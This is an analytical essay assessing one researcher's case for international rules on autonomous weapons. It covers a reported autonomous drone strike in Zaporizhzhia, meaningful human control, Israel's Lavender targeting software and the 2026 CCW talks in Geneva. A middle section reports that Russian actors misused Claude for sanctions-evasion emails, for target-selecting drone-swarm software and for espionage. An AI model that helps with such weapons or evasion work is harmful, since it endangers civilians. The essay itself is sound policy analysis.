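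The evidence is good but incomplete. Most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, but the newspaper's reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones from the attack that had failed to explode. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone was very probably the same type, but outsiders cannot check exactly how it worked.

It is less clear that the software chose the wrong target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, wrote that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians sheltering there. If so, the drone never reached the propane tanks, and the deaths came from a flying error and the decision to send it to a petrol station in a city. A pilot watching the video might have flown over the building or turned away, but nobody had that chance.

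The strike is stronger support for Marijan's claim about testing than anything in the 2024 essay. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia, an inhabited city, since May. Ukraine is also testing target-selection software in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August, no deaths had been reported from those tests.

The Molniya's history also fits Marijan's account. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the drone to civilian engineers and volunteers working at the "garage" level, before the Russian state began financing and mass-producing it. CSIS also identified 705 AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems. American companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, most of it ordinary commercial electronics, while China supplied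 less than 9 percent of the total.

Sanctions have not stopped this trade. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) noted that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how such evasion can work for other goods. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude, the American company's AI model, to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European products and to draft emails that hid who the buyers were.

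### Russian developers and Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that a group in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the software was meant to select targets, including people, and order detonation without human involvement. The developers trained it on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy". Anthropic concluded that they were a small freelance team that took both civilian and military contracts. They claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company blocked their accounts.

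This was almost certainly a separate case from the Zaporizhzhia strike. The developers were working on FPV drones, whereas the Molniya resembles a small model aeroplane. Their activity began in mid-May, and Russia was already testing its autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia that month. Neither The Insider nor Meduza reports any link between the two cases, or that the swarm flew in combat. The cases are easy to confuse because news of them overlapped. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article links its mention of the three deaths to a news briefing whose headline is about Anthropic's disclosure.

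As the swarm shows, Marijan's argument now also applies to general-purpose AI models, a commercial product that barely featured in it in 2022. These models can now do some of the engineering, so a small team needs fewer specialists. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software.

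Anthropic also described the technology spreading through theft, a route that Marijan's essays leave out. Hackers it linked to Russian espionage used Claude in operations against Ukrainian and European targets. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

### The case for speed

Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, defended fast innovation in Foreign Affairs in 2024. They expected "increasingly autonomous weapons systems and powerful algorithms" to dominate future wars, and believed the United States had fallen behind Russia and China in testing them. They proposed a nimbler military that awards shorter contracts and buys new technology sooner.

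Marijan replied that people who complain about slow defence ministries rarely consider what the resulting weapons will do to civilians, the environment or global security. She wanted "innovations in diplomacy" to keep up with the technology. Her criticism is fair, but it does not answer their main point, that an army which adapts too slowly may lose. Zagorodnyuk makes that point more forcefully, arguing that in Ukraine the usual sequence of tender, development, testing and production takes so long that the enemy has adapted before the weapon arrives. People also die because of such delays, including civilians the army is defending.

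A better reply would separate changes that need to be fast from those that don't. Much of what Ukrainian workshops do in days, such as repairing drones, swapping components and adjusting designs, leaves a pilot in charge. An army could keep doing this work quickly while taking much longer to approve software that selects targets. It would still be at risk if its enemy used such software without waiting, as Russia appears to have done in Zaporizhzhia. Better procurement at home cannot remove that risk.

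## Human control and the case for international rules

Marijan proposes a treaty that binds both sides as the answer to an enemy that will not wait. In Scientific American, Marijan asked diplomats to prohibit autonomous weapons in some cases and regulate them in others, but did not say which cases. In the 2023 Leiden lecture, Marijan was more specific, calling for an international framework to regulate systems that select and attack people without meaningful control by their operators. By December 2024, Marijan wanted to ban some of these systems outright. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* ends with a call for a legally binding treaty that prohibits systems with too little human control, or with a serious risk to civilians, and regulates others.

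This falls well short of a ban on autonomy. The treaty would presumably regulate an interceptor that attacks only other drones, for example by limiting where a crew may switch it on, and ban a drone that hunts soldiers along a tree line with no link to its crew. Both examples are guesses from the principle, since Marijan has not published a list. In *Overcoming the Challenges of Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an interview with Canada's CDA Institute that probably predates the invasion, Marijan also advised states to regulate how armies use these weapons, because a rule about a specific system would be irrelevant within a few years.

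### When a human in the loop is not enough

The proposal depends on what counts as control. Richard Moyes, who directs the disarmament group Article 36, coined the term "meaningful human control" and later refined it with the researcher Heather Roff. They said such control requires predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and a way to hold people accountable. Marijan uses their list to explain why approval alone is not enough.

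Software might detect the supply truck on the road past the farmhouses and send the crew a picture labelled "military truck" with a request for approval. Whoever approves the request has made a decision, but the approval adds almost no human control if that person doesn't know why the software applied the label, cannot see the yard behind the truck and has four more requests waiting.

Marijan's *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by Project Ploughshares in June 2025, describes two ways human control can fail. A person may supervise a fleet of autonomous drones but be unable to intervene in real time, or may approve a target without being able to understand how a neural network chose it. More time would help in the first case but not the second, so a rule that only requires human approval solves neither problem.

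Automation bias adds to the problem. In an interview for Puddister's *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare* (2025), Marijan compared it to following a GPS down the wrong road on the assumption that Google knows better. Screen design can worsen the bias by making users more likely to accept a recommendation.

Marijan's main example comes from Gaza. The 2024 essay on start-up culture for Project Ploughshares cites Yuval Abraham's reporting in +972 Magazine on Lavender, AI software the Israeli military used to generate target lists. A human reviewed each list, but commanders apparently spent an average of 20 seconds per target and often checked only that the person was male. Marijan told Puddister that some of these systems had increased Israel's targets in Gaza from 50–100 a year to 50–100 a day. These details come from journalists, and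 according to Marijan, participants in the UN talks have learned nothing about the technology from Israel itself.

If the reporting is right, a human can be in the loop and still control very little. Gaza is weaker evidence for Marijan's claim that the software increased civilian deaths. Israel was fighting a far larger war than in earlier years, and Marijan attributes much of the harm to attacks on targets in their homes, which commanders chose to carry out. Producing target lists faster makes such a policy deadlier, but nobody can tell from the death totals how many people would have died without the faster lists.

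The use of Lavender in Gaza also shows a gap between Marijan's concern and the treaty that states have been discussing. Lavender was a decision support system, because people carried out the attacks. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Twenty seconds of human review may be enough to put a system outside that definition. Marijan wants a first, broad agreement that also covers decision support, with further agreements to follow. That would close the gap, but governments that cannot agree on rules for weapons seem unlikely to accept rules for software that advises their commanders.

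According to Marijan, Roff has become uneasy about how people use the term, which Roff thinks has come to mean a degree of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. An artillery crew, for example, cannot call back a shell. A treaty that required a chance to intervene until the last second would forbid terminal guidance whenever the radio link drops, but it would still let the army fire shells that may kill more bystanders. Roff worries that people will prefer older, more harmful weapons because a human pushes the button. Marijan reports this criticism but does not directly answer it.

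Others find the term "meaningful human control" too vague or too narrow. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argues that most policy proposals rest on vague calls for such control or for "appropriate human judgment". *What is meaningful human control anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues for building in control earlier in a weapon's life. It also points out that the law of armed conflict requires weapons to comply with its principles but does not explicitly require human control.

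Marijan would accept whatever term the most states can agree on, provided it preserves significant control. But the United States prefers "appropriate care", which Marijan considers vague because it comes with no specific requirements. This is a fair complaint, but it also applies to "meaningful human control" unless the treaty includes something like Roff and Moyes's list. Even then, negotiators would have to decide how much of each item is enough. Marijan doesn't say, for example, how long a drone may fly without a link before its crew has lost control.

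### Precision and responsibility

Marijan disputes the argument, made by some supporters of autonomous weapons, that better aim would spare civilians. In 2020, she and Jaramillo argued that good aim cannot fix a bad choice of target. In the CDA Institute interview, she argued that armies have often used precise weapons carelessly, and that precision does not settle whether the army should have attacked at all.

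This reply shows that precision is not enough, but not that autonomous drones would kill more civilians than the weapons an army would otherwise use. For people living near the front, that comparison matters most. It probably supports Marijan's position for now, because the drones' software is bad at telling soldiers from civilians, but better cameras and models could change that.

Marijan's older argument, that a court cannot hold a machine to account, would still apply despite such progress. Leah West, a lawyer at Carleton University whose work Marijan discusses, thinks existing law can accommodate autonomous weapons and that commanders who rely on them may risk criminal liability. If West is right, the gap in accountability is smaller than Marijan fears. But a court would struggle to convict a commander who could not have foreseen what the software did, and Marijan's demand that operators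 understand their systems is aimed at that problem.

### Why Marijan wants rules soon

Marijan argues that rules are urgent because armies learn from wars, so the fighting in Ukraine will shape what other militaries build. Repeated use can then make autonomous warfare seem normal. The principles that the United States and its allies write for themselves will not restrain their adversaries. Marijan concludes that the rules have to be shared, and that delay encourages states to test weapons that are not ready.

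The spread of Ukrainian and Russian methods supports the first part of this argument, but the claim that practice becomes a norm is less certain. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them in 1997, so a common weapon can still lose its legitimacy. Practice can also favour restraint, as it did when Ukrainian units insisted on a human check. Still, it is easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it, and some time may remain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances. However, ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

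Marijan's doubts about national principles are well founded. A Western pledge of "appropriate care" did not stop the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Such pledges are fragile even among allies. In June 2025, Marijan said the future of the US-led declaration that contains the phrase was uncertain under Donald Trump.

Ukraine is the difficult case, because a treaty that helped it lose the war would protect few Ukrainian civilians. Marijan's proposal partly addresses this by leaving much of the useful technology alone. It does not forbid autonomous navigation, which produced the large gains that pilots described to CSIS, and it would probably allow interceptors too. But Ukraine would have to give up drones that fly into a jammed area and choose which soldiers to attack.

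That could be a serious loss if Russia kept such drones. West advises commanders to hold back systems that might violate the law even when this increases the danger to their own forces, and Marijan presents the advice as something to build on. It is easier for an officer in Ottawa to accept than for one defending Kharkiv. Marijan's proposal would require everyone to agree to the same standards, rather than ask Ukraine to hold back alone, so it needs Russia's cooperation. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the European think tank cep similarly concludes that Western rules on human control are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that states can verify.

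### Whether states would keep to a treaty

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and is now a vice president at CNAS, considers a total ban unrealistic and favours more specific limits. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that armies ultimately change according to what works on the battlefield. If one side's machines make worse but faster decisions, the other side may feel it has to follow.

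Neither Marijan nor Scharre asks for a total ban, so their positions are closer than they might seem. Scharre pointed out that warships have had automated defences since at least the 1980s against missile attacks too fast for a human to handle. Marijan's proposal could permit these defences and still forbid the use of software to hunt people.

But a partial ban could also fail, because armies will want exemptions for whatever wins battles, perhaps including drones like those reportedly tested near Bakhmut in 2024. Scharre has no easy alternative. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too violently, but he sees no good way to pause a war.

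Verification is the largest gap in the proposal. Marijan wrote in 2025 that international forums need to develop ways to verify commitments, report incidents and reduce risks together, but did not explain how verification would work for a cheap drone. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell what a drone's software does by looking at its casing. Marijan's sensible advice to regulate use makes verification even harder, because inspectors would need to know what the crew did on a particular flight.

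Investigators can sometimes find out afterwards who selected a target, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require drones to record this, and Marijan wants systems that outsiders can audit. But a drone usually destroys itself in the strike, and an army at war has strong reasons to hide its records.

Puddister raised a related objection, that powerful states simply break the law. Marijan agreed that they violate international humanitarian law constantly, but said the existing rules were better than nothing. Weaker states can use the rules to show how others have wronged them, and even the United States went to great lengths to justify invading Iraq. This is a reasonable defence of having laws, but it would not reassure a Ukrainian commander who suspects that Russian drones are choosing their own targets.

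Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that states do not have to choose between a treaty and nothing. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that some policymakers see value in political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. These can influence behaviour and prepare the way for binding law. Marijan agrees that several forums can help build norms, and expects more than one agreement. The two disagree about the first step, which Marijan insists must be legally binding.

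There is only modest evidence for Blanchard's incremental approach. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Later talks built on these principles, but Russia and Ukraine still tested drones that select their own targets. States have never agreed on a binding treaty, though one might not have stopped the testing either.

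### The talks in Geneva

Marijan reported in Scientific American that Russian diplomats thwarted the discussion at the UN meeting in March 2022, claiming that sanctions prevented them from participating properly. She added that the United States, India and Israel, each with a veto in the CCW, were also fighting regulation.

Support for negotiations grew anyway. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. Some shared Marijan's view of what to ban. At a meeting in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report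 by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript from the UN (2026).

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States largely wanted to leave controls to individual states, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Another proposal allowed until 2028. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced that 98 states backed a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

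*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, and describes a closed meeting partly from what delegates said in the hallways. Russia's head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The majority made repeated concessions, first on whether the result would be a protocol, the CCW's usual form of binding law, and then on whether it would be binding at all.

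At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the drafters had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the other phrase. States then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

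The deleted phrase was very close to Marijan's two-part proposal. Some of the idea survives, because the conference president said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which states could regulate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). But clarifying what existing law forbids is a smaller task than writing new prohibitions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that people could see the glass as half empty. Someone who accepts Blanchard's incremental approach may find two more years of work on a text worthwhile. The outcome fails to meet Marijan's 2024 demand for a binding treaty, and Russia and the United States can each block anything stronger in 2028.

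Løvold thinks states that want real rules must now look outside the CCW. Marijan suggested in 2025 that the UN General Assembly could provide a more relevant framework, though some major states insisted that the CCW was the right place. The General Assembly can vote without consensus. States also negotiated the 1997 mine ban outside the CCW, and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain the countries that signed it, and perhaps companies in those countries that sell drone components. It would not create the shared standards that Marijan called for in the 2022 article, and Ukraine would have to decide whether to give up a weapon that Russia would keep.
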